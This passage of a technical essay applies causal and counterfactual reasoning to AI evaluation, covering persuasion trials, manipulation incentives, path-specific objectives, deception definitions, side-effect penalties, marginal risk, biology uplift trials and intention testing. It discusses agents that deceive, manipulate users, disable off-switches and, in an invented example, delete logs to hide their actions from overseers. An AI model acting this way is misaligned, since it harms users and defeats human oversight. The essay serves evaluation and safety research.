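| Disagrees either way | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Persuasion rate | 25% | 58% | 92% |

If the message never dissuades anyone (the monotonicity assumption again), the persuasion rate is exactly 25%. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, consider this assumption plausible for persuasive messages, which push people in one direction, but point out that forceful or manipulative messages may provoke resistance. The assumption is therefore harder to defend for the messages that worry evaluators most.

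Even without it, the average effect implies that, ignoring sampling error, at least 19.7% of people in the second petition study would sign after the persuasive conversation but not after the neutral one.

The range of possible persuasion rates is wider when some people decline to use the system. Suppose researchers offer a chatbot to half of the participants in a trial, and half of those accept. Without the offer, 40% agree with the proposal. In the group with the offer, 27.5% use the chatbot and agree, and 20% decline it and agree. Even if the chatbot never turns anyone against the proposal, its persuasion rate for the whole population could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%, because nobody knows how the people who declined would have responded to it.

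Bounds are still enough to answer some questions. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2025) applies them to televised election debates and finds that even the upper bounds on persuasion are modest.

### Influence that bypasses reasoning

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them think the matter over. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. An average effect can't distinguish the two, because participants may have changed their minds for good reasons or bad ones, so Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy".

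In the second petition study, a strategy based on information about the issue raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, and one based on escalating commitments raised it by 20.6. Someone who saw only these two numbers could not tell which strategy relied on reasons.

Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative tactics in transcripts did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A model may use many tactics that don't work, or achieve a lot with a few. The content of a message can also be a poor guide to whether it is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by describing real recent crashes.

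An evaluator could try to measure how much of the average effect bypassed reasoning by estimating a natural direct effect, with reasoning as the intermediate variable. A simpler experiment would vary the quality of the argument. If 55% of people also agreed with the proposal after a bad argument for it, good reasons could not explain the whole 15-point effect. But the experiment would not show which individuals had reasoned well.

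Another option is to change the people or their circumstances. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a recommender system that earns a reward whenever a user watches something. Users watch anything that matches their taste, and they watch addictive content whether or not it does. A system that learns their tastes therefore earns as much as one that shows only addictive content. If users stopped finding addictive content tempting, only the second system would lose its audience.

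#### Covertness and disclosure

A trial can also test whether influence depends on people not noticing it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent that tried to change their beliefs, and some saw notices during the conversation pointing out its manipulative tactics. On a scale of 0 to 100, beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's goal without the notices and 3.3 points with them. This suggests that most of the influence depended on people not recognising the tactics. However, the averages don't show whether the notices made people reason better or trust the agent less. Similar notices might also weaken an honest argument.

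It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, reply with the example of a guilt trip, which can work on people who know exactly what is happening. The reply seems right, because a person who gives in to a guilt trip still has other options and so isn't being coerced.

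### Incentives to change people

Trials measure a system's influence after it is built, but an analysis of incentives can give a warning earlier. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines an "instrumental control incentive", which exists when a system could use its influence over some variable as a means to more reward. In its example, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect a user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect what the user clicks on.

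Let U be the number of clicks and O(d) the opinions the user would have after seeing posts d. The system has an incentive to control opinions if, under every policy that maximises expected clicks, there are some posts d for which

E[U(O(d)) | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes].

On the left side, the user sees the posts that the system actually chooses but has the opinions that posts d would have produced. U(O(d)) is therefore a nested counterfactual, and the difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect through opinions.

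Checking whether such an incentive is possible is much easier than measuring it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows the incentive if and only if it contains a path from the system's decision, through the variable, to the reward. The recommender's diagram has such a path, from posts through opinions to clicks. A designer can see the path without any data, but the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The system also may not act on the incentive, since it may lack the ability or the training.

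Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model of the user's original preferences would make the predictions, so changing the user's opinions would no longer increase the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click on with their original preferences. If it was trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions may include the effect the designers wanted to exclude.

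### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The system's objective then counts only the reward that does not flow through its influence on the delicate part. For an action a and a default action ā, the objective is the expected value of

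R(a, Z(ā)),

where R is the reward and Z is the delicate state. The system gets credit for what its action would achieve if the person were in the state that the default action would have produced.

Suppose a recommender can show balanced or polarising posts, and polarising posts agitate more people.

| Posts | Share of users agitated | Click rate if calm | Click rate if agitated | Overall click rate |
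|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 40% | 60% | 42% |
| Polarising | 60% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

A system that maximises clicks chooses polarising posts. If balanced posts are the default, and moods and responses to posts are independent in the way the mediation formula requires, the path-specific score for polarising posts is 90% × 30% + 10% × 80% = 35%. Balanced posts keep their score of 42%, so a system that maximises the path-specific score chooses them.

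The 35% figure depends on a coupling, because it combines the mood people would have with balanced posts and their response to polarising ones. If the table gives the click rates that would result from setting everyone's mood, the score without the independence assumption could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the ranking here, because the whole range is below the 42% for balanced posts. If balanced posts had scored 38%, the designer would have needed to know more to rank the two options.

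#### What the designer must know

To compute the objective, a designer needs a causal diagram, a default action, a forecast of the delicate state under that default, and a way to predict the reward when the state and the action don't match. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't identify the objective once effects extend beyond a single time step. The objective can require one variable, such as the time someone spends in an app, to have two values at once, as with the neighbourhoods in the section on fairness. A designer can compute the objective in a simulation, where the noise is known, but has to make assumptions about real users.

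Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to approximate the state under the default. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how the state usually changes, or hold the state at its starting value. They tested all three in a simulated recommender with ten user types and ten article types. Each slowed the drift in users' preferences without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Path-specific objectives remove the reward for changing people, but the system may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. They consider stability hard to prove.

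The system can also exploit a change it didn't seek. In another of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but if the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path. A recommender with such an objective might likewise show polarising posts to someone who was already agitated.

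#### When the causal diagram is wrong

If the designer's diagram leaves out a path, the system can still earn reward through that path. Suppose polarising posts also give people a habit of checking the app, which raises the click rate of calm users from 30% to 50%. If the diagram omits this habit, its effect counts as legitimate. The path-specific score for polarising posts then rises to 90% × 50% + 10% × 80% = 53%, and the system chooses them, although the designer believes it has no reason to manipulate anyone.

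The designer may also misjudge which variables are delicate and which are ordinary. In the simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty to the platform as ordinary, reasoning that a good service may earn loyalty. If some of that loyalty were addiction, the system would still have an incentive to produce it. Carroll and colleagues add that a person's beliefs and preferences may not have clear boundaries, and that an AI system may represent them quite differently from how its designers do.

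Blocking too many paths in the diagram makes a system less useful. For example, a tutor that gets no reward through its students' beliefs has no reason to teach them anything.

### Deception

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli gave a causal definition, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

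1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The definition of belief refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game between S and T. S is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat. T sees this choice and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains two points if T doesn't attack, and one point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

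In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. When S is weak, T acts as though S were strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak, so T has a false belief. S also intends T's decision not to attack, because a weak S defends only to prevent the attack. It gets two points for defending and one for retreating, but would get three for retreating if T were certain not to attack. S therefore deceives T.

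Sahbane and colleagues can check these conditions by trying every possible setting of the game, because the players' policies determine what each would do. An evaluator can't do this with a human target. Suppose a sales chatbot makes a false claim about a product to two randomly assigned groups of customers, and one group also learns the truth. If 70% of the group that hears only the claim buy the product and 50% of the other group do, then at least 20% of customers would buy after hearing the claim but not if they knew the truth. The share could be higher if learning the truth leads some other customers to buy.

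The other two conditions concern the AI system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that it is often hard to tell what a language model believes, partly because its apparent beliefs change easily with context. Shkolnikov (2026) found in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without a deceptive mechanism. A later section discusses how evaluators can test for beliefs and intentions.

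Sahbane and colleagues also compare two ways to prevent deception. A path-specific objective that ignores S's influence on T makes S honest in the war game. But in a second game, where S can earn points only by telling T something useful, S learns nothing with this objective. Their alternative, shielding, checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects any that fail. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, but it needs a safe policy to start from, and checking every setting may be impractical outside small games.

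### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law contains a counterfactual test for manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that lead people to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". Franklin and colleagues quote the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that have "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting a person's or group's behaviour. It applies only if the system also impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

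Read literally, "would not have otherwise taken" is a but-for test for one person's decision. In the earlier example, where agreement rises from 40% to 55%, anywhere from 27% to 100% of the people who agreed after the message would otherwise have disagreed. Such a trial can't show that the message was more likely than not to have changed a particular person's decision.

The same trial is sufficient if we need to show only that the system changed some people's decisions, since at least 15% of people would agree only because of the message. This reading seems better suited to a ban on placing a system on the market, because such a ban doesn't depend on any one victim's claim.

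An average can miss manipulation even on the group reading. Suppose a chatbot persuades half of its users to buy an investment and the other half to sell it, depending on which choice earns its operator more. The share of users who buy might not change. A better trial would record whether each person made the choice the system was trying to get from them. To do this for the control group too, the evaluator would have to determine the system's target choice for each person before assigning anyone to a group.

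Evidence of influence also doesn't establish the other requirements. A trial of persuasion doesn't show that the system impaired anyone's ability to decide, as explained above. Researchers also can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, as Akbulut and colleagues note, so they measure minor effects and treat them as signs of a larger risk. The words "likely to cause" let a regulator estimate the probability of harm without proving that it happened to anyone.

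Franklin and colleagues object that the Parliament's text covers distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. A system could change what someone wants long before they act on it, and the connection would then be hard to prove. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries similarly about chatbots that reinforce a user's negative emotions over months or years. The Act does cover harm that builds up over time, but Krook doubts that it will prevent this kind, since each conversation may seem insignificant. He also doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI will protect them, and cites evidence that such labels can increase their trust. The notices in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* were more specific, because they pointed out tactics as the agent used them. Researchers would need a much longer trial to find out whether those notices would still work after months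 of conversation.

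## Side effects and added risk

An AI system can also do damage that brings it no benefit. A robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because the vase is in the way and the robot's reward doesn't depend on it. Designers can't list everything a system should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on changes that the task doesn't require.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

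task reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette will still do so, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but it won't break a vase just to save a few steps. The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure of deviation, and a poor choice of either can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

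### Three baselines

One way to measure side effects is to compare the world with its starting state. This works if the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to keep the world as it was, a behavior the researchers call interference.

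The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to touch it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back, which is called offsetting.

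*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had acted as it did up to the latest step and then done nothing. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, one step later the vase is falling and will break even if the agent does nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate what happens after the action and after doing nothing, and compare the two. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is not always enough. In its example, an agent has to open a door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent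 is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

With the inaction baseline, the agent would have a reason to close the door. This is also offsetting, but the designer wants it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, combined with a task reward for the vase being safe rather than for removing it from the belt. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. This seems the better solution, because no baseline depends on which effects the designer wanted.

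Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent with a stepwise baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get from the current state to the baseline state. After any irreversible change it takes its highest value, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

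d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum covers all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from s to x. If γ is 1, this is the chance of ever reaching x, and a smaller γ also penalises delay.

Suppose a room contains ten vases, a state records only which of them are broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase rules out the half of the states in which it is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two rules out three quarters of the states, which raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. The tenth vase adds only 0.001, so an agent that has already broken several has little reason to spare the rest.

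Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ is the total future reward the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) to put it on a standard scale, then multiply it by a weight λ. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. In small simulated worlds called gridworlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, apparently because damage tends to affect many goals at once.

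The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage actions such as disabling an off-switch. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that is about to be shut down.

Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five gridworlds. A "pass" means the agent avoided the behaviour in the column heading.

| Penalty | Pushes crate into corner | Bumps into person | Disables off-switch | Puts rescued vase back | Blocks passing pallet |
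|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

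Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The version of attainable utility that passed every test had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later applied the method to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which small disturbances can spread chaotically. In one example from the paper, preserving a single auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to leave alone green cells that an ordinary agent disturbed.

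Recent work has used the idea as one component of larger systems. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends attainable utility to agents that are unsure what state the world is in. The resulting penalty ranks below obedience, access to the off-switch and honesty, but above the task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as weaker language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) extends the concern about side effects to language models that use software tools, and *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals.

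*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and the 2020 future-task method protect only the agent's own options. A robot that locked a person out of a room might receive no penalty if the robot could still get in.

### The vase and the wind

In a deterministic world, questions about interventions and counterfactuals (the second and third rungs) have the same answer, so running the baseline in a perfect simulator shows what would have happened. In a world with chance events, whether a side-effect penalty needs counterfactual knowledge depends on what it compares.

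Suppose a gust of wind breaks a vase on 10% of days, whatever the agent does, and the penalty is the difference that the agent makes to whether the vase is broken. There are three ways to calculate it:

- Compare averages. The vase breaks on 10% of days with the agent and on 10% without it, so the penalty is 0.
- Compare each day with a separate simulated day on which the agent does nothing. The vase is broken on the real day only with probability 10% × 90% = 9%, and on the simulated day only with the same probability. The average penalty is 18%, although the agent has done nothing to the vase.
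- Compare each day with what would have happened on that day, under the same wind. The vase is in the same condition either way, so the penalty is 0.

Now suppose the agent moves the vase from the windowsill to a shelf by the door. The wind can no longer reach it, but a slamming door breaks it on 10% of days, and gusts and slams never occur on the same day. The move saves the vase on 10% of days and causes it to break on a different 10%.

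| Comparison | Agent leaves the vase alone | Agent moves the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0% | 0% |
| Separate simulated day | 18% | 18% |
| Same day, same wind and door | 0% | 20% |

Only the same-day comparison shows that the agent has changed anything. It is on the third rung because it needs the joint distribution of the vase's condition with and without the agent. An experiment that gave the agent control on randomly chosen days would find 10% breakage in both groups of days, which would show only that the agent causes the vase to break on between 0 and 10% of days. If the evaluator also recorded gusts and slams, comparing averages within each kind of day would reveal the effect.

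The dispute over whether this effect should count is the same one as in the section on harm. Someone who owns all the vases may not care which ones break. If each day's vase belongs to a different person, the owner of a vase that the door broke has a complaint that the average does not show.

Each Qᵢ in attainable utility preservation is an expected value, and the penalty uses the absolute difference between its values for acting and for doing nothing. Both values start from the same current state, so an evaluator could in principle estimate them by repeatedly returning to that state and randomly choosing whether to act. Nayebi's version also subtracts one expectation from another, so both versions are on the second rung and need only knowledge of interventions.

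The future-task method of 2020 rewards an agent for keeping later tasks possible, but only those that would also have been possible under the baseline. When chance is involved, its formula draws the agent's future and the baseline future independently. Suppose a later task needs an intact vase, which has a 90% chance of surviving the wind if the agent does nothing. An agent that does nothing gets credit only if the vase survives in both futures, and the probability of that is 90% × 90% = 81%. Shielding the vase from all wind raises the probability to 90%, so the agent has a reason to interfere.

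Krakovna and colleagues recognise this difficulty and give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen, and should not break the vase itself the other 90% of the time. They conclude that the agent's effects should be compared with a specific counterfactual, using the same random seed (the number that determines a simulator's chance events) for both futures. In the calculation above, doing nothing would then score 90%, and shielding the vase would add nothing. They prove that their method avoids interference in deterministic worlds, but say it is unclear how to hold chance fixed outside a simulator. A later section discusses how far evaluators can do this by re-running an AI system with the same noise.

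*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a third-rung penalty much like the one Richens and colleagues propose for harm. The penalty is β times the harm rate relative to a reference action. If a broken vase stood for a patient's death, the penalty would apply to the 10% of cases in which moving the vase breaks it, and would not be reduced by the 10% in which moving it saves it.

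### Marginal risk

AI developers face a similar problem when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Many assess its marginal risk, sometimes called counterfactual risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including a world without AI models, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

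Marginal risk is a second-rung quantity because it compares the probability of a harm if the company releases the model with the probability if it doesn't. Developers can't run a randomised experiment on a model's release, so they have to estimate marginal risk in parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks each scenario into steps, uses historical frequencies and expert judgement to estimate the baseline risk without language models, and then estimates how much the models add. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, since they could not occur without an AI system.

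Some wording in company policies sounds more like the but-for test. Williams and colleagues report that under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. Before release, this can be assessed by comparing the scenario's probability with and without the model. After an attack, whether it would have happened without the model is a third-rung question.

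#### How the baseline changes the result

Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 1% without AI, and each of five successive models adds 0.2 percentage points. If each model is compared only with the one before it, all five stay within a limit of 0.3 points, even though together they double the risk relative to a world without AI. A baseline that moves with each release resembles the stepwise baseline, under which an open door becomes part of the default. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can let total risk rise unnoticed, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

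Comparing a model with a competitor's can also hide a shared risk. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, withdrawing only one would not prevent it, so each company can say that its marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing both would prevent the attack. The match and the lightning in the forest fire example have the same structure.

As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remained more protective than the other developer's. Williams and colleagues reply that some risks grow with the number of users. If a chatbot harms a fixed share of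 its users, a second, equally unsafe chatbot with its own users harms additional people.

Delayed effects are a problem here too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm a downloadable model could eventually cause, because people can later retrain it in ways that weaken its protections. It also finds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

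### Uplift trials

Developers and researchers can measure part of the marginal risk with an uplift trial, by randomly giving some people access to an AI model and comparing their performance with that of people without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that mimic the steps for making a virus. One group had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other had the internet but no language models, so the baseline was close to a world without AI.

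| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and participants.

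Ignoring sampling error, the cell culture results imply that between 13.5% and 44.7% of people would succeed with the models but fail without them. At the upper end, the models would also cause failure for 31.2% of people, who would otherwise have succeeded.

For public safety, however, the number of people who can complete a dangerous task usually matters more than which of them the model helped. That number depends only on the marginal distributions, but a trial that reports only average scores can still miss it. Suppose one model adds one point to everyone's score on a skill test, while another adds 50 points to one person in fifty and nothing to the rest. Both raise the average by one point, but the second may take a few people past the level they need to do serious damage. A large enough trial could detect this without any counterfactual knowledge by measuring how many people pass that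 level with and without the model.

Trials are rarely large enough to reliably include the few people a model might help greatly. If a model greatly helped one person in a hundred, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person. Hong and colleagues checked whether the effect on cell culture varied with reasoning ability or with experience of biology or language models, and found no clear differences. But these checks could easily miss a small group with an unusual combination of skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has even fewer participants, 10 in one cohort and 47 in another.

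An average over everyone can also hide opposite effects on different groups. In a simulation in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026), showing a success story raised engagement by 0.505 among human users and lowered it by 0.418 among AI bots, so the overall effect was only 0.043. An imperfect classifier for identifying humans was enough to recover most of the effect on them. In a trial of dangerous capabilities, researchers would want to know the effect on people who intend to cause harm, but they have no comparable way to identify such people among volunteers.

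## Inferring an AI's beliefs and intentions from its behaviour

An evaluator can measure an AI system's effects on the world without knowing what the system expected to happen. But whether the system intended an outcome, foresaw harm, or meant to be fair depends on its own model of the world, which may be wrong.

An agent can want an outcome and cause it without intending to cause it that way. Philosophers illustrate this with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The definitions of intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and in Ward and colleagues both imply this conclusion. To determine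 what Louis intended, an investigator who knew every causal fact about the crash would still have to find out what he believed.

### Definitions of intention

Ward and colleagues start from a simple idea. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth $20,000 and the insurance pays $50,000, so Bob gains $30,000. If he were certain to get the $50,000 anyway, he would do better by leaving the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain $30,000 by starting the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. (Lawyers sometimes count nearly certain side effects as "indirectly" intended.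 This definition does not.)

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had earlier written the condition as

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, O(a))].

Here a is the action taken, a′ is an alternative, U is the agent's utility, and O(a) is the set of outcomes O with the values they would have under a. The agent intends to affect O if the condition holds for some alternative and O contains no unnecessary outcomes. The right-hand side is a nested counterfactual, but the probabilities are the agent's own, so the definition requires knowing the agent's model, not the true joint distribution. For Bob, whose gains and losses add up, knowing the agent's average expectations is enough.

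Which outcomes an agent counts as intending depends on the alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money either way.

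Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, the trolley stops before it reaches five people only because it hits a man on a side track. Someone who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has separate variables for the two, but intends the death as well if the model treats them as one event.

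The two definitions differ on which outcome an agent intends. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, it is the best outcome the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues' counterexample is a recommender system that gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the system cannot cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends users to "watch" in their sleep but does not intend awake users to watch. Ward and colleagues avoid this by identifying which outcomes, in which circumstances, gave the agent its reason to act. They prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model.

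### Testing intention by experiment

Evaluators usually can't read an AI system's utilities and beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention: a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when the evaluator guarantees that outcome. They prove that this definition agrees with their first one for an agent that chooses the best policy under every such guarantee and departs from an alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

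Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes a log of its own actions. It might want to free disk space, or to keep people from reading the log. An evaluator could run it many times under three conditions, with these invented results:

| What the evaluator arranges | Runs in which the agent deletes the log |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Disk space is already free | 28% |
| Nobody can read the log anyway | 5% |

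These results suggest that the agent usually deletes the log to keep people from reading it. The comparison is on the second rung (interventions), because it requires only the deletion rate in each condition.

Whether the agent had this reason on one past occasion is a third-rung question. Suppose it deleted the log last Tuesday. Would it have left the log alone that day if nobody could have read it? The probability that it would have is between 83% (25/30) and 100%, by the same calculation as for the probability of necessity. More runs would not narrow this range, because chance may affect the agent differently each time.

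The evaluator must also decide whether to change the environment or only what the agent believes about it. The agent may not notice if the log is made unreadable, and if it suspects a test, it may not believe a claim that the log is unreadable. In either case, the agent might keep deleting the log, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that it wasn't trying to hide anything.

An agent's intentions are harder to test when it has several reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and who would not donate for just one of these benefits. An evaluator who guaranteed one benefit whether or not she donated might see her donate anyway and wrongly conclude that it was not among her reasons. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator would have to test combinations of outcomes, and ten possible outcomes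 have 1,023 combinations. Ward and colleagues accept that a full check is infeasible.

Researchers have applied the definition to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

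Intentions are harder to infer in language models, because a sentence added to guarantee an outcome may also convey something else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A third prompt that named C-4 without saying the user could already make it would help separate these explanations from the literal one. If the model refused that prompt too, its earlier refusal would not be evidence of intention.

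### Many inner models fit the same behaviour

Suppose an evaluator has watched an AI system in one environment and wants to know what it believes or what it will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what the evaluator can conclude. They assume that the system acts as if it had a structural causal model and chose the action with the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each of its actions match the training environment:

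P̂(V | do(d)) = P(V | do(d)) for every action d.

P̂ stands for the system's beliefs, P for the true probabilities, and V for all the recorded variables. Grounding gives the system accurate second-rung beliefs about its own actions. It does not guarantee accurate beliefs about interventions on other variables, or about how the same person's outcomes under different actions are related.

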